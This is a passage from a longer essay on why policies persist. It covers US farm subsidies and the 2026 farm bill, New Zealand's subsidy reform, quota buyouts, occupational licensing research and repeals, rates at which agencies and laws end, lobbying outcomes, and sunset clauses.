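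*Higher Federal Payments Won’t Prevent Farm Income Decline* (Good, 2026) reports the Department of Agriculture's forecast that direct payments will reach $43.6 billion in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025 after inflation. Of this, $27.1 billion is supplemental and disaster aid. Price Loss Coverage and Agriculture Risk Coverage, the programmes that Congress designed to handle bad years, account for only $11.2 billion. The total averages about $23,000 per farm and a little over $300 per American household, though large farms get much more than small ones.

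The leaders of both agriculture committees agreed on a five-year farm bill and released it in early December 2026, the first such agreement since 2018, according to IANS's *US farm bill deal cites tariff damage* (2026). Congress had not yet passed it. The first commodity provision in the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (2026) again suspends permanent law.

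### Reforms that lasted

New Zealand cut farm support much more than the United States did, and did not restore it. By the early 1980s its government was supporting farmers with guaranteed minimum prices, cheap loans, tax breaks and subsidised fertiliser, together worth about a third of what farms produced. In July 1984 a new Labour government took office facing a currency crisis and a large deficit, and it removed most of this support within a few years.

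The crisis made the old policy hard to afford, and other conditions made reform easier. New Zealand exported most of its farm output, so the government could not fund farm support by raising prices for domestic shoppers. Labour did not depend much on rural votes, and the single-chamber parliament gave farmers few ways to block the reform. The main farmers' organisation had also begun to accept that subsidies were feeding inflation and raising its members' costs. The government cut protection for other industries at the same time, which made the reform look fairer and eventually made farmers' supplies cheaper.

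Land prices fell sharply after the subsidy cuts, as one would expect if buyers had paid for the subsidies, and farmers who had borrowed to buy land were in serious trouble. High interest rates and a rising currency also contributed. The government offered grants to farmers who left and helped others renegotiate their debts. Officials had feared that about 8,000 farms might fail, but only about 800, or 1 percent of all farms, were forced to sell. Farmers kept far fewer sheep and moved into dairy, deer, forestry and wine. Some intervention survived, including export monopolies for certain products, but support is now among the lowest in the rich world.

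American reformers had more success with peanuts and tobacco, where Congress ended the quotas by compensating their owners. Peanut growers with a quota could sell at a high supported price in the domestic market, while others had to export their peanuts or sell them for crushing at much lower prices. By 2002 trade agreements were letting in more foreign peanuts, which threatened to reduce the quota's value every year. Congress abolished the peanut quota and paid its owners 11 cents a pound each year for five years, about $1.3 billion in total.

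Production then moved to places where peanuts were cheaper to grow. Virginia's peanut acreage fell by more than half within a few years, while South Carolina's grew several times over. The buyout ended the limit on who could sell at the best price, but peanut farmers still received subsidies because they joined the ordinary price-linked programmes.

The tobacco buyout of 2004 was a more complete break with past policy. Tobacco quotas had kept American leaf expensive, and cigarette makers were buying more leaf abroad. Officials responded by cutting the quotas roughly in half in the years after 1997, so owners' holdings were shrinking. Many owners no longer farmed and rented their quotas to growers. Congress offered owners $7 for each pound of quota and active growers $3, spread over ten years. The government collected the cost, about $10 billion, from tobacco manufacturers and importers, so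 the industry that wanted the change paid for it, as in the spectrum incentive auction.

Tobacco prices fell by roughly a fifth, and many small growers quit growing the crop. The number of farms growing tobacco dropped from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007, though the number had already been falling quickly before the buyout. The remaining farms became much larger. Congress has not brought back the quotas or the price support.

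A quota is separate property, so the government can count it, buy it and abolish it. After the tobacco buyout, the former owners had their money and no longer shared an asset to defend. A general crop subsidy gives the government nothing similar to buy. The 1996 payments went to people who kept farming the same crops, faced the same risks and could ask for help again. Both quota buyouts also came when outside competition was reducing the quotas' value, which probably made the offers more attractive, and buying out tobacco growers in 1960 would have been much harder.

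### Is farm risk still a good reason?

Defenders of farm support can point to risks that outlasted the Depression. A farmer pays for seed, fuel and fertiliser months before knowing the size of the harvest or the price it will fetch. Private insurers struggle to cover drought because it can ruin a whole region at once. Governments also cause some of the losses. In *Senate Asked to Advance Farm Relief Package* (Martin, 2026), farm groups cite several years of losses, high costs and weak crop prices, and fuel and fertiliser did become much more expensive during the Iran war. It is reasonable to compensate farmers for losses from a trade war or an armed conflict that they could not have planned for.

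These risks are real and are still a reason to help farmers, but they justify some programmes much better than others. Crop insurance fits best, because farmers pay part of the premium and collect when their yields or revenue fall. It is also permanently authorised, so it would continue if a farm bill expired. Price Loss Coverage fits in part, because its payments vary widely. They were $253 million in 2025 and will be about $6.8 billion in 2026. Risk does not justify raising reference prices every year from 2031 whether or not farming has become riskier, nor does it justify support for mohair.

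The 2026 figures are mixed evidence. Good reports that net farm income will fall by 11.8 percent to $143.6 billion, which is still above the inflation-adjusted average for 2006–2025. Critics can fairly ask why an above-average year needs $27.1 billion in extra aid. But income would be only about $100 billion without government payments, and a national total can hide heavy losses among grain farmers while cattle ranchers do well.

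New Zealand's farmers face price risk with very little help, which suggests that farming can survive without it. Their experience is a weaker guide to weather risk, because New Zealand's mild, wet pasture has fewer crop failures than Kansas. The stronger objection to the American system is that repeated rescues change how farmers plan. Little Apple Post's *Republicans seek $11B in farm aid* (2026) reports that some economists think emergency payments are becoming regular income, and that critics think they encourage overproduction. A farmer who expects Congress to step in after a bad year has less reason to save, switch crops or buy better insurance, and so is more likely to need rescuing the next time prices fall.

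## Occupational licensing: what measurement across states and trades shows

Each American state decides which jobs need a licence and how much training to require, so economists can compare states with and without a given licensing rule. They cannot easily make the same comparison for farm programmes, which are mostly national. Licensing also covers hundreds of trades across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, which gives researchers enough cases to count how often these rules end.

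### How a licence works

A licence requirement makes it illegal to do a job without meeting the state's conditions, usually schooling, an exam or supervised experience. Certification is a weaker rule, under which anyone may do the work but only qualified people may use a certain title. Registration often requires little more than giving one's name to an agency and paying a fee. In most licensed trades, a state board handles applications, writes the detailed rules and disciplines people who break them.

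States can set very different requirements for the same job. Plemmons and Timmons (2021), in *Regulation and Economic Opportunity*, report that a barber needed 2,100 hours of training in Iowa and 800 in New Hampshire. States also differ in which jobs they license. Timmons, Trudeau and Seevers (2026), in *2026 State Occupational Licensing Index*, track 246 occupations and find that the average state licenses about 123 of them. Every state licenses doctors, lawyers, barbers and manicurists, but only one licenses ocularists, who make artificial eyes.

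For *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) collected the laws on more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. They estimate that the share of workers in licensed occupations rose from about 6 percent in 1950 to more than 20 percent. Even if licensing had stopped spreading in 1950, the share would have reached 12 percent, because jobs that already needed a licence grew faster than others. New laws peaked in the early 1970s and have since become much less common.

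The latest official figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, show that 21.6 percent of employed people, about 35 million, held a licence in 2025. A private survey found 29 percent in 2008, but the lower official figure is not evidence of a decline, because the private survey asked different questions and the official survey has asked about licences only since 2015.

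### Pay, jobs and moving between states

The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger produced the best-known estimates of how licensing affects pay, using questions they added to national surveys in 2006 and 2008. In the 2006 survey, licensed workers earned about 15 percent more than unlicensed workers with similar education and experience. In the 2008 survey, which covered roughly 2,500 people, they earned about 18 percent more. Some later studies using larger official surveys found smaller gaps.

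A comparison like this cannot show how much of the extra pay is a rent, because licensed workers may be more able in ways a survey doesn't measure, and part of the extra pay compensates them for their training. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019) avoided some of these problems by comparing neighbouring areas across state borders where only one of the two states licensed an occupation. They found that licensing reduced the number of people in the occupation by 17 to 27 percent on average.

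Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023) tried to add up the gains and losses from licensing, using occupations that some states license much more heavily than others. They estimated that licensing an occupation raises its wages by about 15 percent and cuts its employment by about 29 percent. Customers valued the licensed service more highly, which made up for about 80 percent of the higher price. But the higher wages covered only about 60 percent of what the required training cost workers. This is close to what Tullock predicted for people who join a protected trade late.

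Licences can also make it harder to move between states. Janna Johnson and Kleiner (2020) studied 22 licensed occupations and found that people whose licence depended on a state-specific exam were 7 percent less likely to make such a move than people in other occupations. An earlier draft put the difference at 36 percent, so the result is sensitive to the method. They found no such effect for occupations with a national exam.

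Many states have responded by recognising each other's licences. Under "universal recognition", a licensed worker who moves can keep working without repeating the training or exams (Knee Regulatory Research Center, 2024). Arizona passed the first such law in 2019, and 28 states had one in 2026, the same number as in 2025. Some cover only people who become residents, and others apply only if the old state's requirements were "substantially similar", which may exclude workers from the states with the lightest rules.

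Recognition of out-of-state licenses has spread much faster than repeal of licensing requirements. One likely reason is that recognition harms incumbents less. They face some extra competition from people who have already qualified elsewhere, but newcomers to the trade must still train.

### Quality and safety

The best evidence for a safety benefit comes from early midwifery laws. States and cities began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, so Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) could compare deaths before and after each law with deaths in places that did not yet have one. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by about 7 percent. Bradley Larsen and colleagues (2020) found a more modest benefit in teaching. Between 1991 and 2007, states with stricter requirements had fewer secondary teachers from the least selective colleges, although a college's selectivity is only a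 rough measure of how well its graduates teach.

Other studies find higher prices without better results. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) compared the teeth of Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. Recruits from states with strict dental licensing had no healthier teeth, though dentists there charged more. Chiara Farronato and colleagues (2024) used records from an online platform for home repairs and found that customers paid more attention to reviews and prices than to licences. Stricter rules were associated with higher prices but not with greater customer satisfaction.

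These results can be reconciled because the studies make different comparisons. The midwifery study compares having a licence with having none, while the dental study compares strict licensing with less strict licensing. Quite possibly, a basic requirement protects patients and each further requirement mostly protects dentists. The trades also differ. A midwife's mistakes could kill, and families had little way to judge her skill beforehand, whereas a homeowner can learn a fair amount about a plumber from other customers.

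### Why existing workers rarely object

When a state begins licensing a trade, it usually exempts the people already in it, which is known as grandfathering. Alabama's barber law of the early 1970s gave a certificate, without an exam, to anyone who could show within six months that they were already cutting hair in sanitary conditions. The exemption spares a barber with twenty years' experience the hardship of going back to school, but it also removes the law's most likely opponents. Existing barbers pay a small fee and can expect less competition, while the people who will have to pay for 1,500 hours of barber school are not yet in the trade.

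Carollo and colleagues add that grandfathering gives boards a reason to keep raising requirements, because current members of the trade do not have to meet the new ones.

The economist William White argued that grandfathering also makes a licence harder to remove than to introduce. Thornton and Timmons (2015) explain the reasoning in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*. Pay rises slowly after a licence begins because the exempted workers leave gradually, but after repeal new workers can enter at once and pay may fall quickly.

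Suppose a licence eventually raises pay by $6,000 a year, but the increase builds up by $300 a year over 20 years. Someone with ten years left to work when the law passes gains

300 + 600 + … + 3,000 = $16,500 in total.

If the state repeals the licence after pay has risen by the full amount, and pay immediately falls back, a worker with ten years left loses $60,000. That worker has probably also paid for the required training. Workers can't sell a licence as they could a taxi permit, but those who entered later paid tuition and gave up earnings to get one, so they have much the same grievance as Tullock's second permit holder.

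*Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering*, by Suyoun Han and Kleiner, supports the first half of this argument. In 13 occupations that every state licenses, pay was higher the longer the law had been in force, even for workers who had been exempt from it. Alabama is a partial exception, because its reported number of barbers fell sharply soon after its law took effect, despite the exemption. The second half is harder to check because few states have repealed a licence.

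### Eight repeals in forty years

Thornton and Timmons searched for occupations that had lost their licence requirement over about four decades and found eight cases. No central record exists, so they went through the reports of state legislative auditors and the newsletters of an association of licensing officials.

| Occupation and state | How the licence ended | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
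| Naturopaths, Virginia | Legislature ended it in 1972, when only four people held one | A bill to restore it failed in 2011 |
| Private investigators, Colorado | State supreme court struck it down in 1977 as too vague | Voluntary licence from 2011, compulsory from 2015, expired in 2021 |
| Watchmakers, Wisconsin | State abolished the board in 1979 | No known attempt to restore it |
| Funeral directors, Colorado | Legislature repealed it in 1981 | A 2024 law restores it from 2027 |
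| Barbers, Alabama | State dropped it in 1983 | Restored in 2013 |
| Watchmakers, Minnesota | Legislature repealed it in 1983, with fewer than 100 watchmakers left | No known attempt to restore it |
| Egg candlers, Colorado | Legislature ended it after a 1994 review | No known attempt to restore it |
| Interior designers, Alabama | A state court struck it down in 2004 | The state still protected the job title |

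Most of these trades were small or shrinking. Egg candlers, who hold eggs up to a light to check their quality, already worked for wholesalers who had their own reasons to sell good eggs. Barbers and funeral directors were larger groups, and both have got their licences back or soon will.

Alabama's cosmetologists joined barbers in supporting a licence for barbering, even though the two trades compete. Thornton and Timmons suggest that customers see the trades as nearly interchangeable, so an open market in barbering also held down cosmetologists' prices. By contrast, Virginia's doctors opposed a licence for naturopaths, saying that it would confuse patients about the difference in training. The licence would also have made a rival profession more respectable.

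Colorado's licensing of funeral directors is the hardest case to explain by lobbying alone. The industry asked for a new licence many times, and state reviewers repeatedly advised against it because they saw no evidence that a licensing board would improve matters. In 2023 investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at one funeral business, and the legislature passed a licensing law the next year. One scandal in four decades does not prove that a licence would have prevented it, but it gave the public an obvious reason to want more protection.

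Thornton and Timmons say they may have missed some cases, since audit reports are incomplete and states use words like "licence" and "certification" loosely. They also found nine states where politicians had recently tried to remove several licences at once, but these attempts almost always failed. In Indiana, the sponsor of a 2012 bill covering barbers, cosmetologists and others withdrew it after one week. Critics had said the state would lose more than $1 million in fees and beauty schools would leave. A school that sells 1,500 hours of compulsory training has as much reason to defend the requirement as the people who have completed it.

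### More repeals since 2015

Kukaev, Thornton and Timmons (2021), in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States*, repeated the search for 2015 to 2020 and found 35 repeals in seven states. Rhode Island passed 20 of them together as part of a budget.

Many of these licences had hardly any defenders. Idaho ended its licence for "cemeterians", who study and preserve cemeteries, because in three decades nobody had joined the board and it had issued no licences. The state also ended its licences for medication assistants, which only one person held, and for athlete agents, all 30 of whom had out-of-state addresses. Michigan's painters and decorators were a larger group, but most seem to have ignored the requirement. A licence that few people hold, or that nobody enforces, brings in little rent. Florida's interior designers are a better test, because many of them testified against earlier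 bills. The state still ended their licence in 2020, although it kept a protected title for those who registered.

Some of the 35 may not have been complete repeals. The Rhode Island list includes physical and occupational therapy assistants, yet the 2026 index, which Timmons also co-wrote, shows both jobs as licensed in every state. Either Rhode Island brought the licences back or the two counts classify the same rules differently.

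The Institute for Justice, which campaigns and sues against licensing, searched more systematically, checking the same 102 lower-income occupations in every state in 2017 and again in 2022. Its *Results* (2022) lists 26 licences that ended and 16 new ones. The repeals amount to about 1 percent of the 2,759 licences in place in 2017, or less than 0.2 percent a year. In the previous five years, across only 45 occupations, states had added 32 licences and ended 8. Those eight repeals suggest that the earlier search, which found eight in forty years, missed quite a few.

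The trend since 2022 is less clear. In an interview published by the Archbridge Institute in 2025, Timmons said that licensing was still expanding and mentioned at least six new licences. The number of occupations in the institute's index fell from 284 in 2024 to 246 in 2026, mainly because the researchers removed duplicates and rules that were not really licences.

Certification and registration laws are much less stable than licensing laws. Carollo and colleagues found that states eventually made more than half of them stricter, while it was "extremely rare" for a state to weaken or repeal a licensing law. A legislature that chooses certification as a compromise may therefore end up with licensing.

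### Boards run by the people they license

Most licensing boards consist largely of people who hold the licence. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, read the laws that created all 1,790 state boards and found that 1,515 (85 percent) must have a majority of members from the licensed professions. About 78 percent can make binding rules.

She also read the minutes of more than 80 boards and found that practitioners often had more control than the law required. Connecticut's board for shorthand reporters had left a public seat empty for five years. On New Jersey's court reporting board, vacancies and absences had given practitioners a majority for every decision since 2014. In South Carolina, the public member of the dental board could not vote on licensing exams. Her sample was not random, because many boards do not post their minutes.

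Practitioners know things that outsiders don't, such as which mistakes are dangerous, but they also decide how many competitors they will have. They don't always use their expertise to remove bad colleagues. Freakonomics, discussing Allensworth's later book, reports her conclusion that boards help too many bad practitioners stay in work.

A dispute over teeth whitening brought the issue to the Supreme Court. Dentists in North Carolina had complained that other businesses were whitening teeth for less. The state's dental board, which had six practising dentists among its eight members, sent at least 47 letters ordering those businesses and their suppliers to stop. The state's dental law did not mention whitening, but the board warned in many of the letters that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, and the businesses stopped offering the service.

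In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. States are normally immune from federal antitrust law, but a board controlled by active practitioners shares that immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto them, and not work in the trade.

More than a dozen lawsuits against boards soon followed. NASBA's *The US Supreme Courts Decision in NC Dental* (2015), from the association of state accountancy boards, describes governors and legislators creating new forms of supervision and warns them against "knee-jerk reactions". In 2017 Mississippi set up a commission that can approve, change or veto many boards' new rules, and in 2020 it let the commission review existing rules too.

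The membership of dental boards barely changed. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guardians or Gatekeepers?* compared state laws before the ruling with those ten years later and found that no state had reduced practitioners' share of the seats, which averaged about 85 percent, and three had added seats for them. Texas cut its public members from five to two. The Court did not forbid practitioner majorities, and a state can comply by supervising the board, so the foundation, which sues governments over licensing, overstates the problem when it says that almost all dental boards violate the Court's standard. Most states that acted seem to have added a supervisor and left the dentists in their seats, the change that took the least from the profession.

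### Public demand or professional lobbying?

Comparing states is a good way to tell whether a licence is necessary. If 48 jurisdictions let anyone design interiors and little harm results, the safety argument for licensing in the other three is weak. There is no comparably good evidence on whether the Jones Act's rationale still holds. The method doesn't work for surgeons, because every state licenses them.

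It is much harder to tell why licences exist and last. Carollo and colleagues scored 770 occupations on how much harm a mistake could do, how complex the work is and how closely workers deal with the public. States were more likely to regulate higher-scoring occupations and generally regulated them earlier, as we would expect if legislators were trying to protect people.

Professional associations also mattered. Carollo and colleagues identified when each state's association was founded for nine professions, including dentists, nurses and accountants. The chance that a state regulated the profession rose by 20 percentage points within five years of the association's founding. Associations formed at different times in different states, so a national change in opinion is unlikely to be the only explanation.

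Even so, it does not fully separate lobbying from public demand. A local scandal could prompt practitioners to organise and voters to want a licence at the same time. The nine professions also do fairly risky or complex work, so the public might have wanted licensing even if their associations had not asked for it. And the data concern how licences begin. A group that was strong enough to get a licence may not be the reason it survives decades later, when legislators are busy with other issues and customers have come to assume that someone checks practitioners' competence.

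Lobbying is easiest to see in the licensing of barbers and cosmetologists, because their work scores low on both risk and complexity but every state licenses them. Dirty razors and harsh chemicals can hurt people, but health inspections could address those dangers at much lower cost than a year of school. Politicians have tried to end these licences more often than almost any others and have nearly always failed. Alabama, the only state to go without a barber's licence for thirty years, has since brought it back.

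## How often laws and agencies end, and whether expiry dates work

In their first search, Thornton and Timmons found eight repealed licences in forty years, which suggests that rules almost never end. Counts that cover more of American government vary widely. In one, federal agencies hardly ever close, while in another, most of the agencies created since the Second World War were gone by 1997. The results depend a good deal on which agencies or laws researchers count and what they treat as an ending.

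### Survival rates and hazard rates

A survival rate is the share of a group that still exists after a given time. A hazard rate is the chance that something ends in a particular year, given that it has lasted until then. Suppose a government has 100 agencies and closes 10 of them in the first year and 9 of the remaining 90 in the second. The hazard rate is 10 percent in both years, and the survival rate after two years is 81 percent. If the hazard rate never changes,

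survival rate after t years = (1 − hazard rate)^t

Small differences in the rate at which agencies end each year become large over decades. At 1 percent a year, 74 percent of agencies last 30 years, compared with 29 percent at 4 percent a year.

### Do agencies live forever?

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 were still operating in 1973. About 85 percent survived the fifty years, which means that an average of about a third of a percent ended each year.

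Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman had counted agencies at only two dates. An agency that opened in 1935 and closed in 1946 was not counted, so the sample missed many short-lived agencies. Kaufman also covered only agencies inside the executive departments, which may be less likely to be closed than independent ones.

Lewis instead traced 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using the government's manual, which lists closed agencies in an appendix. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. His article gives this as 62 percent, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the correct figure of 59 percent. Dividing the 251 endings by the agencies' combined lifespan of roughly 6,500 years gives an average annual rate of just under 4 percent, more than ten times Kaufman's.

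But Lewis defined the end of an agency fairly broadly. The definition covered agencies that the government abolished along with their work, and also agencies whose name, location and functions all changed, even if the staff and some of the work carried on. In 1995 Congress closed the Bureau of Mines and dropped most of what it did. The same year it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, and gave its remaining duties to a new board. Both count as endings, even though railroads still had a regulator. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once it has legal authority for it. The study is therefore good evidence that agencies end, but much weaker evidence that rules do.

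An agency's risk of ending at any given time was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House as it was under divided government. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order, presumably because closing them usually takes another statute.

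### Programmes and statutes

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied spending programmes instead of agencies. Their data covered all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to University of Chicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 1 percent chance of being terminated outright, and a 4 to 5 percent chance of either ending or changing into something else. At those rates, about 10 percent of programmes would be terminated outright within ten years, and more than a third would end or change.

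After about ten years, programmes became much less likely to be ended. Berry and Howell explain this partly by the time interest groups and officials have had to build up around a programme. The theory of entrenchment predicts this pattern, but the rate at which surviving programmes end can also fall over time when no programme gains any defenders.

The average repeal rate can fall as laws age even if no individual law becomes harder to repeal. Suppose a legislature passes 100 laws. Fifty are badly made and have a 20 percent chance of repeal each year, and the other fifty are sound and have a 1 percent chance. In the first year, the average chance of repeal, or hazard rate, is 10.5 percent. After ten years, about 5 of the bad laws and 45 of the sound ones are left, and the average has dropped to 3 percent because most of the bad laws have been repealed. To distinguish this effect from entrenchment,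 a researcher would need to know how the defenders of particular programmes changed over time.

Formal repeals of important laws are rarer still. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counted 89 major repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012, or about one every 18 months. They have since compared types of bill over a 60-year period, and Ragusa reports in *Undoing Past Policies* that bills to repeal a law were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. One reason is that sponsors of a new law can adjust it to win votes, while a repeal offers little to bargain over because members either keep the law or go back to what came before.

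Repeals were most likely within ten years of a law's passage. They came mainly when a united party had just won Congress after a long time in opposition, and Ragusa found little sign that lawmakers were trying to fix laws that had stopped working. Similarly, British ministers between 1989 and 2012 tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had set up, and missing performance targets did not put an agency at greater risk. So even where laws and agencies often end, this may have little to do with whether the reasons for creating them still apply.

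A count of repeals also misses most of the ways a law can lose its force. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) mentions court rulings, loss of funding and expiry. After the 2024 elections, Ragusa predicted that Republicans would struggle to repeal the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that subsidised clean energy, because companies in many Republican districts were receiving the money. Congress did not repeal it, but the budget law of July 2025 ended or shortened many of its tax credits, so a company that had planned around them could still lose the subsidy.

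| Study | What it followed | What counted as an ending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 agencies, 1923–1973 | Disappearance by the second date | 15% ended, about 0.3% a year |
| Lewis | 426 agencies created 1946–1997 | Abolition, or a new name, place and functions | 59% ended, about 4% a year |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | 2,059 programmes, 1971–2003 | Termination only | 1% a year in the first decade |
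| Berry, Burden and Howell | The same programmes | Termination or major change | 4–5% a year in the first decade |
| Ragusa and Birkhead | Major federal laws, 1877–2012 | Formal repeal | 89 repeals |

The Institute for Justice's figure for state licences, less than 0.2 percent a year, is lower than any of these rates. Licensing rules may be unusually durable, but the figure may also be low because the institute counted only the complete removal of a licence.

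### Laws that barely passed

None of these counts shows what would have happened without the original decision. If a legislature would have passed the same law five years later anyway, the first vote explains little of the law's long survival. Freitas-Groff, in *How long do policy changes matter?* (2023), addressed this problem by studying more than 800 state policies that voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. All the results were within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, so the policies that passed were probably much like those that failed, and chance largely decided which ones passed.

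A hundred years later, just under 80 percent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had barely failed. Many of the failed policies passed within the first few decades, but after that the gap hardly narrowed. A narrow defeat could therefore last as long as a narrow victory, which supports the worry that the absence of a rule can also become entrenched.

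Freitas-Groff's explanation challenges the theories of Tullock and of Coate and Morris. He found no evidence that policies created their own support. Persistence looked much the same across subjects and was lower for policies that affected many people directly or had received a lot of news coverage. The best-fitting explanation was that people pay attention to an issue around the time of the vote and then stop thinking about it.

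Carpenter and Moss warned against mistaking this kind of neglect for capture, and it may well be the usual reason that old laws survive. Particular laws may still be entrenched. Many ballot measures create no rents, so an average over hundreds of them is weak evidence about a rule such as the Jones Act, whose beneficiaries have an office in Washington and follow the rule closely.

### Ninety-eight lobbying fights

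Measuring how much those offices achieve requires a sample that includes dull fights as well as scandals. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) sampled organisations from the lobbying reports filed with the federal government, and those that filed more reports were more likely to be chosen. The researchers asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last issue that had crossed their desk. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to what clinical social workers could charge for nursing home visits.

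The study used interviews and documents to identify the main participants in each issue and what they wanted. It counted everyone who sought the same outcome as one "side", whether or not they worked together. Of the 214 sides, 130 wanted some change and 84 wanted to keep things as they were. About 40 percent of the 2,221 participants were government officials.

Baumgartner (2008) reports in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* that nothing had changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, and on 58 after four. Changes were usually large, with 27 significant and 13 modest ones after four years. The Cato Institute, reviewing the finished book, notes that defenders of existing policy often did not have to mobilise.

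Money was a poor predictor of which side won. Where the two sides could be compared, the side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 percent of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 50 percent. One reason is that rich and poor groups often wanted the same outcome, so the gap in money between the two sides was smaller than the gap between individual groups. The side with more high-level government allies won 78 percent of the time, although only 23 issues allowed that comparison.

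Money helped defenders somewhat. In a statistical model of the two-year results, a side defending existing policy had a 76 percent chance of success if its resources were weak compared with its opponents', and 94 percent if they were strong. But its chance was 29 percent if the administration was actively pushing for change, compared with 88 percent if it was not. The Jones Act's defenders faced such a push from the administration in 2026.

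Wealth can still shape policy even when spending does not predict policy change. Baumgartner argues that existing policy already reflects the power of the groups that fought over it in the past. If an industry won a favourable rule in 1950 and is just as strong today, the rule will stay the same, and the industry's spending this year will not predict any change. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because the theory would also explain a lack of correlation between money and change. The sample also probably undercounts disputes fought entirely in courts or agencies, where the Cato Institute's review suggests that organised interests may do better.

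One of the 98 issues shows how an obsolete measure can last with no lobby behind it. Congress first taxed telephone service in 1898, as a luxury, to help pay for the war with Spain. It dropped and revived the tax more than once, and a century later it was collecting 3 percent of nearly everyone's phone bill. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign to end the tax that had almost 100 groups in support, a well-connected lobbying firm and no organised opposition. The House voted for repeal in May 2000 with two members against.

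The Senate had other priorities and never took up the bill. Supporters attached repeal to a spending bill, but the president vetoed it for other reasons. By the next Congress, the budget surplus was gone and the government wanted the money. Part of the tax ended in 2006, after several courts ruled against it. The rationale for the tax had clearly lapsed, but its only beneficiary was the Treasury, which did not need to lobby to keep it.

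### Making silence end the rule

A sunset clause is meant for cases like this. It sets a date on which a law or body expires unless the legislature renews it. If the legislature is too busy to act, the rule lapses instead of staying in force. To keep the rule, its defenders have to win a vote that their opponents only need to block.

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, with support from the campaign group Common Cause. It applied to the state's regulatory bodies, including licensing boards, and required officials to evaluate each one before its expiry date. Within about five years, some 36 states had passed such laws.

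Texas followed in 1977, and its version became the best known. Its Sunset Advisory Commission has ten legislators and two members of the public, and reviews about 130 agencies, usually every 12 years. The commission's staff examine whether the state still needs the agency, and the commission holds hearings and makes recommendations. The legislature must then pass a bill for the agency to continue. In several hundred reviews since 1977, the state has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and merged about 50 more into other bodies. Most agencies survive, usually with changes to their powers or management.

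That record is better than we would expect from Kaufman's figures, but it doesn't show how many of the same agencies Texas would have closed without the law. Lewis's federal data have a similar problem. Agencies designed to be temporary ended at nearly four times the rate of otherwise similar agencies, but they often had a job that would have finished anyway, such as selling the assets of failed banks.

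Many states were disappointed with their sunset laws. North Carolina gave up its law in 1981, and by 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended theirs, according to a survey that year by the political scientist Richard Kearney. Reviews took legislators and officials a great deal of time, and the bodies that states abolished were mostly small, so abolishing them saved little. Licence holders came to the hearings, but members of the public seldom did, as Olson would have predicted.

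The method can still work against organised groups. Colorado's reviewers helped keep the funeral trade unlicensed for four decades, although the state still licenses barbers. But this is evidence from only one trade in one state.

### Expiry as an occasion to bargain

An expiry date can also give lobbyists and legislators regular work. Congress created a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981. It renewed the credit about 16 times, sometimes after letting it lapse, before making it permanent in 2015. By then the credit was one of dozens of tax breaks, known as "extenders", that Congress renewed together every year or two.

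The law professor Rebecca Kysar argued in 2006 that this arrangement suits legislators. A company that needs its tax break renewed every year has a reason to keep donating to the members who grant it, which a permanent tax break would largely remove. Expiry also makes a tax cut look cheaper, because official estimates usually cover ten years and count nothing after the expiry date. Congress set the 2001 tax cuts to end after 2010 partly to comply with its budget rules, but later made most of them permanent, as it did with most of the expiring individual tax cuts of 2017.

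The invented permit from earlier, which earned 10,000 dollars a year and sold for 200,000 dollars, helps show why such expiry dates fail to weaken a rule's defenders. If the permit system will certainly end in five years, the permit is worth only about 43,000 dollars, and repeal costs its owner far less. But if buyers expect a 90 percent chance of renewal every time the system is due to expire, they will pay about 147,000 dollars. The owner then still has nearly three-quarters of the original stake to defend, and must also pay for a lobbying campaign every five years.

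Expiry can also give people outside the affected industry something to bargain with. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its session without renewing five agencies, including the board that licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor had held up the renewal to force a special session on unrelated bills, including one restricting which toilets transgender people could use. The threat was useful because nobody wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors, much as nobody wants the milk prices in permanent farm law. The governor called the session, and legislators extended the agencies.

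Congress has avoided such crises in many areas by ignoring its own deadlines. The legal authority for a federal programme often has an end date, but the National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* criticises Congress for frequently funding programmes after that date. This spending totals around $500 billion a year, and the largest item is health care for veterans. The group supports a bipartisan commission to review every agency and recommend which to keep, and the Cato Institute has also called for a federal sunset process. A commission might improve the evaluations, but the deadlines would still have little effect if Congress kept funding programmes after they expired.

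### Review clauses

A review clause requires somebody to reassess a law at set times, and the law stays in force whatever they find. The EU puts such clauses in its digital laws. They avoid the risk of sudden expiry that Texas faced in 2017, but existing policy keeps its usual advantage over proposals to change it.

| | Sunset clause | Review clause |
|---|---|---|
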